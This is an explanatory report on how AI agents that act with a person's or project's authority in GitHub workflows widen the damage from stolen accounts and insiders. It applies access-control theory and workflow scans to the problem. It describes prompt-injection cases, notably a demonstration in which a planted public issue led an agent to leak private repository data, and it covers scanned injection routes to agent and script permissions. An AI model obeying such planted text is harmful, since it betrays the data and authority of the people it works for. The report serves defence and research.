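# Insider threat and stolen credentials when AI agents act with a person's authority in software pipelines

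## How people and AI agents hold authority in a software pipeline

A software pipeline is the chain of steps that carries a change in source code to the people who use the program. Programmers write the change, other programmers check it, machines test and package it, and a public registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript) distributes the result. Each step requires permission, whether to alter the code, start the machines or publish. People have long misused these permissions in two ways. Someone steals a legitimate user's password or key, or a person who properly holds the permission abuses it, which security engineers call insider threat.

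AI agents, a newer kind of participant, are language models that can use tools, such as a command line or the interface of the code-hosting site GitHub, to carry out a task. Agents now review proposed changes, write code and help with releases, using permissions that a person or a project gave them. They are no longer rare. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,392 automated jobs that call them. Someone who takes over a trusted account may therefore gain some influence over every agent that acts on content posted from it, in addition to the account's own permissions. How much this adds to the damage depends on which permissions each person and agent holds at each step.

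### From a proposed change to a published package

A repository holds a project's files and their full history. A few people have write access to it. Anyone else can copy a public repository into their own account (the copy is called a fork), edit the copy, and open a pull request. A pull request is a proposed change, with its title, description, commits, changed files and comments. Someone with write access reviews it, perhaps asks for corrections, and merges it into the default branch, which is the main version of the code.

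Opening the pull request triggers a workflow, an automated job that a repository runs when a certain event occurs. Its instructions are in a file in the repository, so a person who can edit the repository can usually edit the workflow too. The workflow runs on a machine called a runner, normally a virtual machine that exists only for that job. According to Microsoft, a runner can hold repository contents, the text of issues and pull requests, cloud credentials, package-publishing tokens and keys for outside services.

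A token is a string that lets its holder act with the permissions of an account or a workflow. The computer that receives it checks only the string and can't tell who sent it. A secret is a credential that a project stores for its workflows to use. GitHub also automatically creates a token, called the GITHUB_TOKEN, at the start of every job. It works only in the repository that contains the workflow, and according to GitHub it expires when the job finishes, after at most six hours on GitHub's own runners.

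Once the change is in the default branch, a maintainer declares a new version. A release workflow builds the package and uploads it to the registry, often with a publishing token that the project keeps as a secret. Anybody who obtains that token can publish under the project's name from any computer. In September 2025, PyPI (2025) reported that attackers had altered workflows in a wide variety of repositories to send such tokens to outside servers. PyPI found no sign that the attackers had used the tokens on its registry, and invalidated them.

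PyPI offers an alternative called trusted publishing, in which the registry checks which workflow is making the request and issues a short-lived credential, so there is no long-lived token to steal. A scan of PyPI projects' workflows, *github actions security in python packages* (2026), flagged 44,181 repositories for not using it. Even with trusted publishing, anyone who can change the release workflow can still publish a release, unless the project requires a second person to approve each one.

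### When a stranger's change runs near the secrets

The event that starts a workflow is its trigger, and a new pull request can set off two triggers, `pull_request` and `pull_request_target`. Under `pull_request`, GitHub takes the workflow file from the pull request, merged with the current code. A stranger who opens a pull request from a fork therefore controls both the code under test and the instructions for the job. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that GitHub compensates by giving the job a read-only token and no other secrets, and that a project can require approval before the job starts. The stranger can run almost any code on the runner, but there is little there to steal.

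Under `pull_request_target`, GitHub takes the workflow file, and by default the code, from the project's default branch. Because the workflow runs only code that the project has already accepted, GitHub gives it the project's secrets and a token with write access. The trigger is meant for tasks such as labelling a stranger's pull request or posting a test result on it.

This arrangement stops being safe when the workflow's author adds a line that fetches the fork's code and a later step runs it. Fetching the code is harmless by itself, but even an ordinary step such as "run the tests" executes a build script that the stranger wrote, on the same machine as the secrets. Programmers call this a pwn request. Other triggers carry the same danger, including the one that fires when anybody comments on an issue or a pull request, as Fiedler and Larson (2026) warn in *De-fanging dangerous triggers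 in GitHub Actions across an organization*.

Opinions differ on whether `pull_request_target` has any safe use. The survey *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* calls it "unsafe at any speed" and recommends never using it, while GitHub's guide still defends it for jobs that do not use the fork's code. In 2026 GitHub moved closer to the survey's view. In June it changed its standard step for fetching code to refuse a fork's changes in the most common unsafe set-ups, but workflows that fetch the code with other commands, or start on a comment, remain exposed (GitHub, 2026). It then announced that it would block the trigger by default in public repositories from December 2. Owners can still allow the trigger explicitly, and the block does not cover private repositories (GitHub, *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). The May scan of PyPI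 projects had found dangerous triggers in 7,025 repositories. That figure is an upper bound on the exploitable cases, because the scan read only workflow files and could not detect protective settings elsewhere.

In its guide, GitHub tells authors to make sure that a fork's code is "only ever inspected as data and never executed". That rule is sound for a conventional program, but a review agent can follow it by only reading the code and still have its behavior changed by what it reads. In prompt injection, someone places text where an agent will read it, so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The text can be in a pull request's description, a comment or a changed file. Microsoft found attempts in which the instructions were invisible on the web page but present in the raw text that the model received.

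The value of a successful injection to an attacker depends on what else is on the machine. By default, all parts of a workflow job share one zone of trust. GitHub's *Under the hood*, an account of how the company isolates its own agents, notes that keys are stored in settings and files that every process on the runner can see. An agent with a command line can read those keys and may also be able to send them out.

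### Where an agent's authority comes from

An agent has no permissions until somebody supplies them. Developers often do this without deciding to, by starting an agent on a laptop where they are already logged in. The agent's commands then use the developer's stored credentials. Unless the tool restricts them, those commands can reach every repository the developer can, and any cloud keys and private files on the laptop.

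When an agent uses a developer's credentials, the logs record the developer as the actor. GitHub's *audit log events for your organization* lists fields for the token's identifier, the type of programmatic access and the client software, which may help an investigator identify the tool used. But if the person and the agent share one token and one client, an investigator cannot tell from the log which of them issued a command.

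An agent inside a workflow gets the job's token instead, which is narrower and shorter-lived. Comments and commits made with it appear under GitHub's own automation account, github-actions, while the record of the run separately shows whose event started it. Most events caused with this token do not start further workflows, so pushing code with it will not by itself set off a release. The token can still start a workflow that accepts manual starts if the project has given it that permission. As Wang and colleagues point out, the agent may also inherit external credentials from the job. A cloud key among the job's secrets can outlive the job by years and give access to systems far outside the repository. If the agent uses that key, the cloud provider's log will show the identity the key belongs to, but not that an agent used it.

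The tidiest arrangement is to give the agent a separate bot or app identity, with its own name and permissions. GitHub's agent, Copilot, works this way. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes entries that show Copilot as the actor, mark it as an agent, and record the person who started it in a separate field.

However, a bot with a clear log can still have broad permissions. If a bot can write to forty repositories, a person who has access to only one of them but can start the bot or feed it text may be able to use the bot to write to the other thirty-nine. This is called the confused deputy problem. GitLab, a competing platform, says that its agents act under a composite identity, which has only the permissions that the agent and the person who invoked it share, and that its logs record both. This is a vendor's description of its own product, but the design does address the gap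 between the bot's permissions and the person's.

An app does not always act under its own name when it uses a token. In a large campaign in November 2026, attackers used some tokens that had been issued to the app of Fly.io, a hosting company, when users connected their GitHub accounts to it. StepSecurity, a firm that investigated the campaign, found that such a token let the app act as the user, according to Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos*. In working out who did what, a token like that is therefore comparable to the developer's login on the laptop.

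### Three attackers, before any agent is involved

An outsider has no write access and can only open issues, comment, or submit pull requests from a fork. If a project's workflows are sound, this attacker can waste some computing time and try to persuade a reviewer to merge something harmful. A pwn-request flaw would also let them steal the project's secrets. Wang and colleagues assume roughly this kind of attacker and explicitly assume that maintainers' accounts are safe, so we can learn little about stolen accounts from their counts of vulnerable workflows.

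A compromised account is a legitimate account or token in the hands of someone other than its owner. If the account has write access, the difference between the two triggers no longer matters. The runner vendor RunsOn explains that a pull request from a branch of the same repository gets the usual secrets and token even under the safe trigger, because its author already has write access. Users with write access can also start workflows by default, though GitHub (2026) now lets organizations grant write access without permission to start workflows. An attacker can therefore steal the secrets without tricking anyone, by editing a workflow to send them out.

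The November campaign used this method on a large scale. Aikido, a security company, counted 4,837 compromised accounts that opened test pull requests in 61,764 repositories, or about 13 per account. About one in six of those pull requests went to a repository that the account did not own but could write to as a collaborator or organization member. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that the malicious job ran and sent out credentials in more than 1,800 repositories, and that the attacker typically reversed the change within a minute and deleted the run with its logs. The true number may be higher, since outsiders cannot see private repositories.

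Old permissions also give accounts authority over a repository. In an October campaign, two accounts pushed a credential-stealing workflow to hundreds of repositories they could modify. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos*, the targets included repositories inactive for a decade and an Uber project where one account still had write access as the original author.

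Both campaigns needed only a script and a valid token to spread, so any estimate of what agents add has to start from what attackers can already do without them.

Malicious insiders abuse access that was properly theirs. They have the same permissions as a thief who steals their token, but they also know what reviewers look for, can wait for months, and can act without an unfamiliar login that might expose them. However, the logs record their real names, which probably deters some people. Requiring a second person to approve a merge restrains both insiders and thieves, but it does little about a workflow that runs on a side branch before anyone has reviewed it.

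### An invented project

A hypothetical example with numbers makes these differences easier to compare. A small organization owns 40 repositories, and the best known holds a Python library for reading invoices.

| Participant | Direct access |
|---|---|
| Maintainer | Administers all 40 repositories |
| Colleague | Write access to 3 repositories, one of them the invoice library |
| Returning contributor | No write access; the maintainer has merged two of this person's pull requests |
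| Newcomer | No write access and no history with the project |
| Review agent | A bot identity whose token can read and write in all 40 repositories |
| Release workflow | Runs in the library's repository and holds its publishing secret |

The review agent starts on every new pull request, whoever opened it, and reads the title, description and changed files. Its token cannot be the one GitHub creates for each job, because that token gives access to only one repository. The maintainer set up a separate identity for the agent and never narrowed its access. Any workflow in the library's repository can use the publishing secret without a second person's approval.

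Someone who steals the colleague's login can write to 3 repositories and can already take the publishing secret by editing a workflow, so the agent makes no difference to that loss. If the thief can steer the agent, though, it could add write access to the other 37 repositories. The newcomer starts with no write access, so the agent could add write access to all 40.

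## What access-control theory predicts when an agent borrows authority

The review agent in the invented project is a possible confused deputy. Access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which data, has studied problems of this kind since the 1970s. Only some of its results carry over well to agents.

### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers using Tymshare's compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) could name a file to receive its debugging output. To let the compiler record statistics about its use, the company's programmers gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the billing records. A customer who had no permission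 to write to the billing file named it as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own special permission, but could not specify which one to use for a given write. Nobody had stolen a password, and the code that wrote the output had been correct when its programmer wrote it.

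Hardy explained that checking the file name would not solve the problem, because customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, the billing file was not the only sensitive one, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare instead let programs choose explicitly between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and permit the holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file without already having one.

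An attacker who plants instructions in a pull request is in the same position as the customer in Hardy's compiler example. Hardy's remedy, capabilities, still partly works: if a review agent receives a token for only one repository, injected text can't make it use that token on another. But the compiler had one fixed place where a customer could name a file, so its programmers could decide in advance which capability to use for each write. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and its choice of tool depends on all of it. If an agent holds two tokens, injected text can affect which one it uses.

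### A public issue and a private repository

In May 2025, Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, showed the same structure with a language model. Its *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who connects an agent to GitHub through the GitHub MCP server, a program that lets a model use GitHub's functions as tools. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for such connections. The user has several private repositories and a public one containing a small Pacman game.

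Anyone can open an issue in a public repository. The researchers opened one containing instructions for the agent and then, acting as the owner, asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent Anthropic model. It read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it into a pull request on the public one, where anyone could read it. The leak included details of the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

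The attacker could not read the private repositories, but the agent could because it was using the owner's access. Every request that reached GitHub was therefore properly authorized. *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, from heise online, attributes the leak to the server's use of the user's account rather than to a bug in the server. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server alone.

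The owner had a chance to stop the attack, because Claude Desktop, the program in the demonstration, asks by default for confirmation before each tool call. Invariant Labs says that many users choose a standing approval and stop watching, though it gives no count. This single demonstration, on prepared accounts, proves that the attack is possible. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes a similar attack from a year later, in July 2026, when Noma Security showed that a public issue could steer a workflow agent that could read other repositories, including private ones, and post a public comment.

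### Fewer permissions and a second key

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* sets out several design principles, two of which apply directly to agents. The first is least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. An agent whose token covered only the Pacman repository could not have leaked anything from the private repositories. Least privilege also helps investigators after an accident, because fewer programs could have caused it.

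The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to a compiler, because the compiler's programmers know which files it needs. An owner who asks an agent to "fix the oldest bug" may not know which repositories the task will involve, and granting access to every repository is easier than finding out. Invariant Labs concedes that ordinary token permissions are often too rigid for agents. It suggests instead a rule that lets an agent choose any repository but then confines it to that one for the rest of the session.

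The second principle is separation of privilege, usually called separation of duties when it is applied to people. A bank's safe-deposit box opens only with two keys. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that different people or organizations can hold them, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box. The principle applies to much of this report's subject, since a prompt injection is a deception and an insider's attack is a breach of trust.

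GitHub uses both principles in its own system for running agents inside workflows. Its *Security Architecture* describes how the agent's job runs with read-only permissions. To propose a pull request, the agent writes the proposal to a file, and a separate job with write access opens the pull request after a series of checks. According to GitHub, even a fully compromised agent cannot directly modify the repository.

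A second check adds little, however, if the same attack can defeat both. One of GitHub's checks is another agent that looks for leaked secrets and malicious changes. By default it uses the same AI engine as the first agent and receives context from the original workflow, so text that misleads the first agent may also mislead the second. Fixed checks, such as a limit on the number of pull requests, do not have this weakness.

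### How far one account reaches

A list of permissions does not show what an account can achieve indirectly. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that determining whether a person could read a file requires checking who has access now, whether the person could change the access list, whether they could change the list of people who may change it, and so on. Similarly, Myers and Liskov (1997) argued in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* that anyone who passes private data to a program must also trust every other program the data might reach.

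A simple model, made for this text, applies the same reasoning to agents. An account's reach is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can start or feed with text. These added permissions may make it possible to start or feed further agents and workflows, whose permissions count as well, and the process repeats until a round adds nothing new. If P(a) stands for the permissions of account a, then

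R₀ = P(a), and Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ P(g₁) ∪ P(g₂) ∪ …

where g₁, g₂ and so on are the agents and workflows that someone with the permissions Rₙ can start or feed. The sign ∪ means "everything in either set". The process must end because a project has a finite number of permissions.

The result is an upper bound, because the model counts every possible influence as successful. Microsoft recommends that designers make the same worst-case assumption as a rule of thumb, that an attacker with a prompt injection can make an agent do anything it could do in response to its user.

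In the invented project, the review agent reads every pull request, so in the first round the newcomer gains the agent's write access to all 40 repositories. In the second round, the newcomer can use that access to put a new workflow on a side branch of the invoice library, if the agent's token covers workflow files. The agent has its own bot identity, so its commits can start workflows, and the new workflow can use the publishing secret. With that secret, the newcomer could publish a release under the project's name, and a further round adds nothing.

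The table shows how many repositories each attacker could write to, both with the agent described so far and with an agent that uses the colleague's own token.

| Set-up | Newcomer | Thief with colleague's account | Thief with maintainer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 0 | 3 | 40 |
| Agent on the colleague's token | 3 | 3 | 40 |
| Agent on the 40-repository token | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In this model, attackers who start with the fewest permissions gain the most from the agent. A thief who controls the maintainer's account gains no new permissions from any agent in the project. A thief who controls the colleague's account also gains none if the agent runs on the colleague's token, since the agent can do only what the thief could do by hand.

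Such a thief can still gain speed, automation and concealment. An agent can search three repositories for passwords and customer data faster than a person can, and its activity may look like the colleague's usual work with agents. However, a script can provide some of that speed, as the campaigns of October and November showed.

The middle row is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, the newcomer's reach rises from 0 to 3. An agent on a user's own token adds no permissions for that user, or for someone who steals the token, but it can give all of the token's permissions to an outsider who feeds it text, as in the Invariant Labs demonstration. Second, the row assumes the agent has only the colleague's GitHub token. An agent on the colleague's laptop may also be able to use cloud keys and private files. A thief who has only the GitHub token could try to get those by posting a comment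 that the agent will read, so here the agent can escalate the thief's access.

Narrowing the review agent's token helps less if the agent works in every repository. Suppose that for each pull request, the agent receives a token for that repository alone. A newcomer who can open pull requests in all 40 repositories can still reach all 40, but now needs 40 successful injections instead of one.

GitLab's composite identity does better by limiting an agent to the permissions it shares with the person who started it. If the newcomer starts the agent, it has no write access. But the limit doesn't control whose text the agent reads. If the maintainer starts the agent and it reads the newcomer's comment, it has access to 40 repositories, and the comment can influence what it does with them.

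### Rules about what an agent may read

Integrity models address that gap. Integrity concerns improper changes to data or to a program's behavior, rather than improper disclosure. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines what it means for a program to be free of the confused deputy attacks Hardy described and relates that definition to integrity.

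The best-known model comes from Kenneth Biba's 1977 MITRE report for the US Air Force, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*. The report compares direct threats to an attack with a knife and indirect threats to poison hidden in food. Prompt injection is an indirect threat because the attacker leaves something for a trusted program to read instead of acting on the protected repository directly.

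Biba's strict policy gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level. A program may read only data at its own level or higher, and may modify only data at its own level or lower. If a program reads one file and writes another, its level is at most the first file's and at least the second's, so the second file can't be higher than the first. The same holds for each later program that passes the content on, so a stranger's text never flows into anything with a higher level than the text itself.

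That guarantee is strong, but it also blocks necessary work. A review agent that can write to the default branch would have a high integrity level, so it could not read a stranger's pull request, even though reviewing those is part of its job.

The MITRE report also considers two looser policies, both of which have counterparts among agents. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the lowest data it has read. A review agent could read the newcomer's comment but would then lose its right to change trusted code. The report calls this behavior "rather disagreeable" because the program can recover its level only by starting afresh. This matters less for an agent that already starts afresh for each pull request.

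The ring policy restricts writing but lets a program read at any level, and makes the program responsible for checking what it reads. An agent that has a limited token and reads every comment roughly follows this policy. Biba required some form of program verification to ensure that what a program read could not corrupt it. Nobody can yet verify a language model this way, so developers of these agents rely on the model's training.

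In Biba's model, a central authority assigns the levels, which suits an army better than a code-hosting site with millions of independent projects. In 1997, Myers and Liskov proposed decentralized information flow control (DIFC), in which the owners of data set the rules for it and can relax them. That work dealt with secrecy. Krohn and Tromer's *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System* describes Flume, a Linux extension that handles both secrecy and integrity. Each program and file has two labels, each a set of tags. The secrecy label records which private data may have influenced the program or file, and the integrity label records what somebody has vouched for.

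GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes how GitHub has adapted this scheme to its workflow agents. An agent may read an item only if the item's integrity label includes every tag in the agent's required minimum and the agent's secrecy label includes every tag in the item's secrecy label. For writing, the comparisons are reversed.

Suppose the maintainer sets the review agent's minimum to the single tag "approved". A comment from the colleague carries that tag, so the agent may read it. A comment from the newcomer has no integrity tag, so the system blocks the agent from reading it. GitHub says its gateway removes such items before the model receives them and logs each removal.

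The secrecy rule for writing would also have stopped the Invariant Labs attack. An agent that has read a private repository carries that repository's secrecy tag. A public pull request has no such tag, so the rule would block the write. So far GitHub enforces only the other safeguard, which blocks the planted issue. GitHub Next says its system tracks secrecy but does not yet block leaks between repositories.

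### Endorsement

A project that refused every stranger's contribution would soon have few contributors, so the rules need an exception. Under this exception, called endorsement, a trusted person or program raises an item's integrity. Krohn and Tromer explain that in Flume this means adding a tag to the item's integrity label, which only someone who holds the privilege for that tag may do. In the invented project, the maintainer could read the newcomer's pull request and mark it as approved, after which the agent may read it too.

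Endorsing a comment changes its label but not its text, so the endorsement's value depends on whether the maintainer read the same text the agent will read. The maintainer may miss injected instructions that are invisible on the web page. The agent may also read text the maintainer never saw if the author edits the comment after the maintainer endorses it, unless the system withdraws the endorsement when the comment changes.

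Endorsement can also happen by accident. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's comment and posts a summary of it, and a second agent trusts the first one's posts. The stranger's instructions may then reach the second agent at a higher integrity level than they started with, which Biba's policy would forbid. GitHub Next says its filter treats content from a built-in list of trusted bots, including GitHub's own agent Copilot, as approved. Whether that is safe depends on what Copilot read before writing.

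### Labels belong to accounts

All of these rules take the labels as given. According to the MITRE report, the strict policy works only to the extent that somebody has assigned the levels properly. On a code-hosting site, a comment's level normally comes from the account that posted it. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "principal" for the entity that holds permissions in a computer system, as distinct from the human user. The system treats a thief with the right password or token as the same principal as the owner.

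GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and posts malicious comments, the filter still labels those comments as approved. GitHub relies on other defenses, such as the agent's restricted network access and separate write jobs, to limit the damage.

In the reach model, setting the filter's minimum to "approved" cuts the newcomer's reach from 40 repositories to 0, because the newcomer can no longer give the review agent input. The thief with the colleague's account can still reach all 40, because that account can post an approved comment in any of 3 repositories and the agent that reads it has a token for all 40. If the maintainer also limits the token to the repository where the pull request is, and approval counts only in the repository that grants it, that thief's reach falls to 3 and the agent adds no write access for either attacker. A thief with the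 maintainer's account can reach all 40 in every case.

The label doesn't help against a malicious insider, because it is correct. The colleague really does have write access and really did write the comment. The label records the colleague's standing in the project, not their intentions. Lecture slides in Purdue University's *Integrity* point out that a program can't leak a secret without first reading it, but it can introduce bad data without reading anything. Flow rules can track contamination from one place to another, but they can't detect harm that begins with someone the project trusts. Separation of duties helps more here, because an insider must persuade or deceive a second person, and a thief must steal a second account.

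### What the theory leaves open

Researchers can use access-control theory to prove that a path exists or that a certain rule closes it, but the proof covers the model and not necessarily the product. Krohn and Tromer proved that their model of Flume prevents certain leaks, but cautioned that nobody had shown that the program follows the model.

The reach model also leaves out persuasion. A review agent with no write access has no reach as the table defines it, but injected text might lead it to recommend a harmful change to a maintainer, who then merges it. This risk depends partly on how often maintainers accept such advice without checking, which can't be worked out from the agent's permissions.

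The reach model's largest gap is that it leaves out how often an AI model follows injected instructions. It counts a path the same way whether an attack along it works every time or once in a million attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that each injection has a 10 percent chance of success and that attempts are independent. An attacker who makes 40 attempts against an agent with the 40-repository token needs only one success, and so has about a 98.5 percent chance of gaining all 40 repositories (1 − 0.9⁴⁰). If each attempt can affect only the repository where the attacker makes it, 40 attempts, one per repository, yield 4 repositories on average. The narrower token still leaves 40 repositories within the newcomer's reach, but it cuts the expected loss by about nine tenths.

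The 10 percent is an invented figure. The real success rate depends on the model, the wording of the attack and the task, and can't be derived from theorems about labels or permissions. Repeated attempts are also unlikely to be independent, because the same text may consistently fail or succeed against a given model. Invariant Labs showed in May 2025 that the rate was above zero for one model, but did not report what it was.

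## What scans and surveys of real workflows show

Anyone can read the workflow files in public repositories, so researchers can count how many projects let a stranger's text influence how an agent uses its permissions. Wang and colleagues made the most detailed count in May 2026. They looked for what they call agentic workflow injection, in which text controlled by an outsider reaches a language model inside a workflow and affects what the workflow does with its permissions.

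### Two routes from an issue to the repository

Few workflow authors write the code that calls a model, because it is easier to add an action (a packaged step published for reuse) and fill in its settings. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish an action for their coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI), and the main setting is the prompt.

OpenAI's own Codex repository had a workflow of this kind for labelling new issues. When someone opened an issue, the workflow copied its title and body into the prompt, next to the maintainers' instructions for choosing labels. Codex replied with a list of labels, and a later job applied them with a token that could edit issues. The action has a setting that limits who may start Codex, but this workflow set it to a wildcard that allowed everyone.

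This file contained both patterns that Wang and colleagues describe. In prompt-to-agent, an outsider's text reaches the prompt of a model that has tools, and instructions in the text may lead the agent to use those tools. In prompt-to-script, an ordinary script acts on the model's answer. Because the script has the permissions, the workflow can still be open to attack even if its author denies the model every tool.

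GitHub offered a template for summarizing issues that sent each new issue to a model, then placed the model's summary between quotation marks in a shell command that posted it as a comment. If the summary contained a matching quotation mark, the shell would treat that as the end of the text and could run what followed as a command. An outsider who influenced the summary could therefore run commands on the runner. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but 93 of the workflows that the researchers later flagged still had the old version, because corrections to a template do not reach existing copies. An official example for Google's Gemini action had a different flaw, which let a planted issue change the labels on other issues. More than 100 workflows had adopted that example or a close variant.

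### How the scan follows a stranger's text

To find such workflows, the researchers wrote TaintAWI, a program that uses taint analysis. It marks every value an outsider can control as tainted and follows it through the file. The program needs lists of sources (where tainted text enters, such as an issue's title, a comment or a branch name), sinks (where it can do harm) and guards (checks that keep outsiders away).

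Write T(x) for "x is tainted" and x → y for "the value x can flow into y". The analysis then rests on three rules:

- If x is a source, then T(x).
- If T(x) and x → y, then T(y).
- If T(x) and x is a model's prompt, then T(y) for every output y of that model.

The program reports "prompt-to-agent" when tainted data reaches the prompt of an agent that has tools. It reports "prompt-to-script" when tainted data passes through a model's output and then reaches a command that changes something.

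Language models make the third rule necessary. Nobody can tell from a workflow file whether a sentence in an issue will change a model's summary of that issue, so the rule is to assume that it always can. The reach model uses the same worst-case assumption. Without it, the program would have found only 103 of the 496 cases that the researchers eventually confirmed.

When the program finds a path, it looks for a guard on it, such as a list of permitted users, a test of the author association, or a requirement that a maintainer first add a label. It drops the path if the guard would stop an outsider. A list that admits everyone does not count. A prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions does not count either, because the model reads it in the same stream of text as the attack.

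### What the scan found

| Step | Workflows |
|---|---|
| Examined, in 10,792 repositories | 13,392 |
| Contain a path from an outsider's text to a sink | 881 |
| Have a guard that blocks the path | 362 |
| Reported as vulnerable | 519 |
| Confirmed by manual review | 496 |
| Confirmed and previously unknown | 343 |

The confirmed cases make up 3.7 percent of the workflows examined. The researchers confirmed each case by reviewing it under their assumptions about the attacker, which is weaker evidence than a successful attack. But TaintAWI also missed some flaws. The researchers found 13 real cases in a sample of 400 alerts that only other scanners had raised.

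Maintainers' responses offer a partial check on the findings. The researchers prioritized 187 of the unknown cases, in repositories that had attracted some interest or had run a workflow successfully. For 102 of these they found no private reporting channel, so they withheld the technical details and asked the maintainers to open one. They sent formal reports on the other 85 and received 26 responses. Maintainers accepted or fixed 24 cases, and OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports in the other two. The 24 cases are 28 percent of the 85 for which maintainers received details, and none of the listed responses rejected a finding.

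The same study found that only 21 of the 1,033 actions presented as AI-assisted by their publishers or by search results offered a way to control who may start them. That 2 percent exaggerates the problem, because 301 of the 1,033 did not use a language model and a few actions account for most of the use. Anthropic's main action alone appeared in 5,212 workflows, and both it and OpenAI's offer such a control.

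The shares below are the confirmed cases for each action divided by the number of workflows that use it, calculated from the study's counts. They are more informative than the case counts alone.

| Action | Offers a caller gate | Workflows | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-code-action (Anthropic) | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| codex-action (OpenAI) | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
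| claude-code-base-action (Anthropic) | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| run-gemini-cli (Google) | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| ai-inference (GitHub) | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

Nearly four fifths of confirmed cases involve ai-inference, which returns a model's answer and is not an agent as this report uses the term. The study's main finding is therefore more about scripts that use a model's text without checking it than about agents that misuse their tools.

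The table also suggests that a gate built into the action protects far more projects than advice to workflow authors does. Among the 881 workflows with a path, 335 had an effective gate in the action and only 56 had one written by the workflow's author (29 had both). The comparison is imperfect, though, because people use ai-inference largely to summarize and sort new issues, which requires reading strangers' text, and many of them copied the same faulty template.

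The results should also be read with caution because the scan follows only text that the workflow itself copies into a prompt. Wang and colleagues recommend giving the agent only an issue's number and letting it fetch the contents with a restricted command. That closes some routes, but the agent still reads the stranger's text, and a scan of this design would probably no longer detect a path. Agents that collect their own material may therefore look safer in the table than they are.

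The scan also covers pull requests poorly. Issue titles and bodies were a source in 86.5 percent of the confirmed cases and pull-request titles and descriptions in 10.1 percent, but the study's list of sources omits the files a pull request changes. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found that the most consequential route of attack was an agent configuration file added by a pull request.

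### Why a small share can still be a serious problem

Attackers have no reason to pick workflows at random, so the 3.7 percent figure offers little reassurance. TaintAWI checked all 13,392 files in a little over 12 minutes, using about one processor core on average, and an attacker could run a similar search over the same public files.

Some evidence suggests that attackers study their targets. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that gives instructions to AI models but is not displayed on the web page. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen targeted repositories belonging to six large technology companies. Nine named the target agent's actual tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only from the project's workflow definitions. Two,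 in April 2026, targeted the agent that labelled issues in OpenAI's Codex repository. Some of the 43 were probably researchers' tests, since six sent data to services that researchers favor for proving that an attack worked.

The count of 43 attempts is a minimum because it covers only hidden text. Few people were probably trying to exploit such openings in 2025 and 2026, despite the 496 that the scan found.

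The consequences of the 496 exploitable cases also vary, from a wrong label to a command run on the runner. In 391 cases the outsider could affect a GitHub operation such as labelling, commenting or editing, and in 307 they could reach a shell or another tool (many cases fall in both groups). The cases lie in 440 repositories, some of them popular, and a single poisoned release of a widely used package can reach many users. However, the study does not report how many of the runners held a publishing token or a cloud key, which would let an outsider compromise a release.

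### Later counts, and what they add on permissions

Use has grown since May, though nobody has measured the growth with a consistent method. According to Isbarov and colleagues, GitHub's code search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's action, 2,200 for OpenAI's and 1,600 for Google's. The count for Anthropic's action is nearly six times the number of files Wang and colleagues collected, but they excluded forks and duplicates, which a raw search count includes. The search count also doesn't show whether a workflow still runs.

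*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in November, is a stronger source on permissions. It started from about 197,000 active repositories with at least 300 commits, chosen regardless of whether they used agents. It found 9,265 current workflows that run or configure a named coding agent, spread across 4,598 repositories, a little over 2 percent of the sample. The most common tasks were reviewing changes (38 percent) and sorting issues (34 percent). Only about 6 percent of the workflows wrote code.

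Among workflows that start on an issue or a comment, 85 percent restrict who may trigger them, but only 19 percent state which permissions the job's token should have. The rest get the default set by the repository or organization. That default may be read-only, so the other 81 percent are not all over-privileged, but their safety depends on a setting that outsiders can't see and that somebody may change for an unrelated reason. In general, project owners pay much more attention to who can start an agent than to what it can do once it runs, which is what the principle of least privilege is meant to limit.

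The riskiest group is small, with 327 agent workflows that use `pull_request_target`. This trigger runs a job with access to secrets when a stranger opens a pull request. Only 55 percent of these workflows restrict who can trigger them, which leaves about 147 without a detected restriction. Some of those may be harmless, because the researchers looked for declared safeguards and did not test whether the workflows could be exploited.

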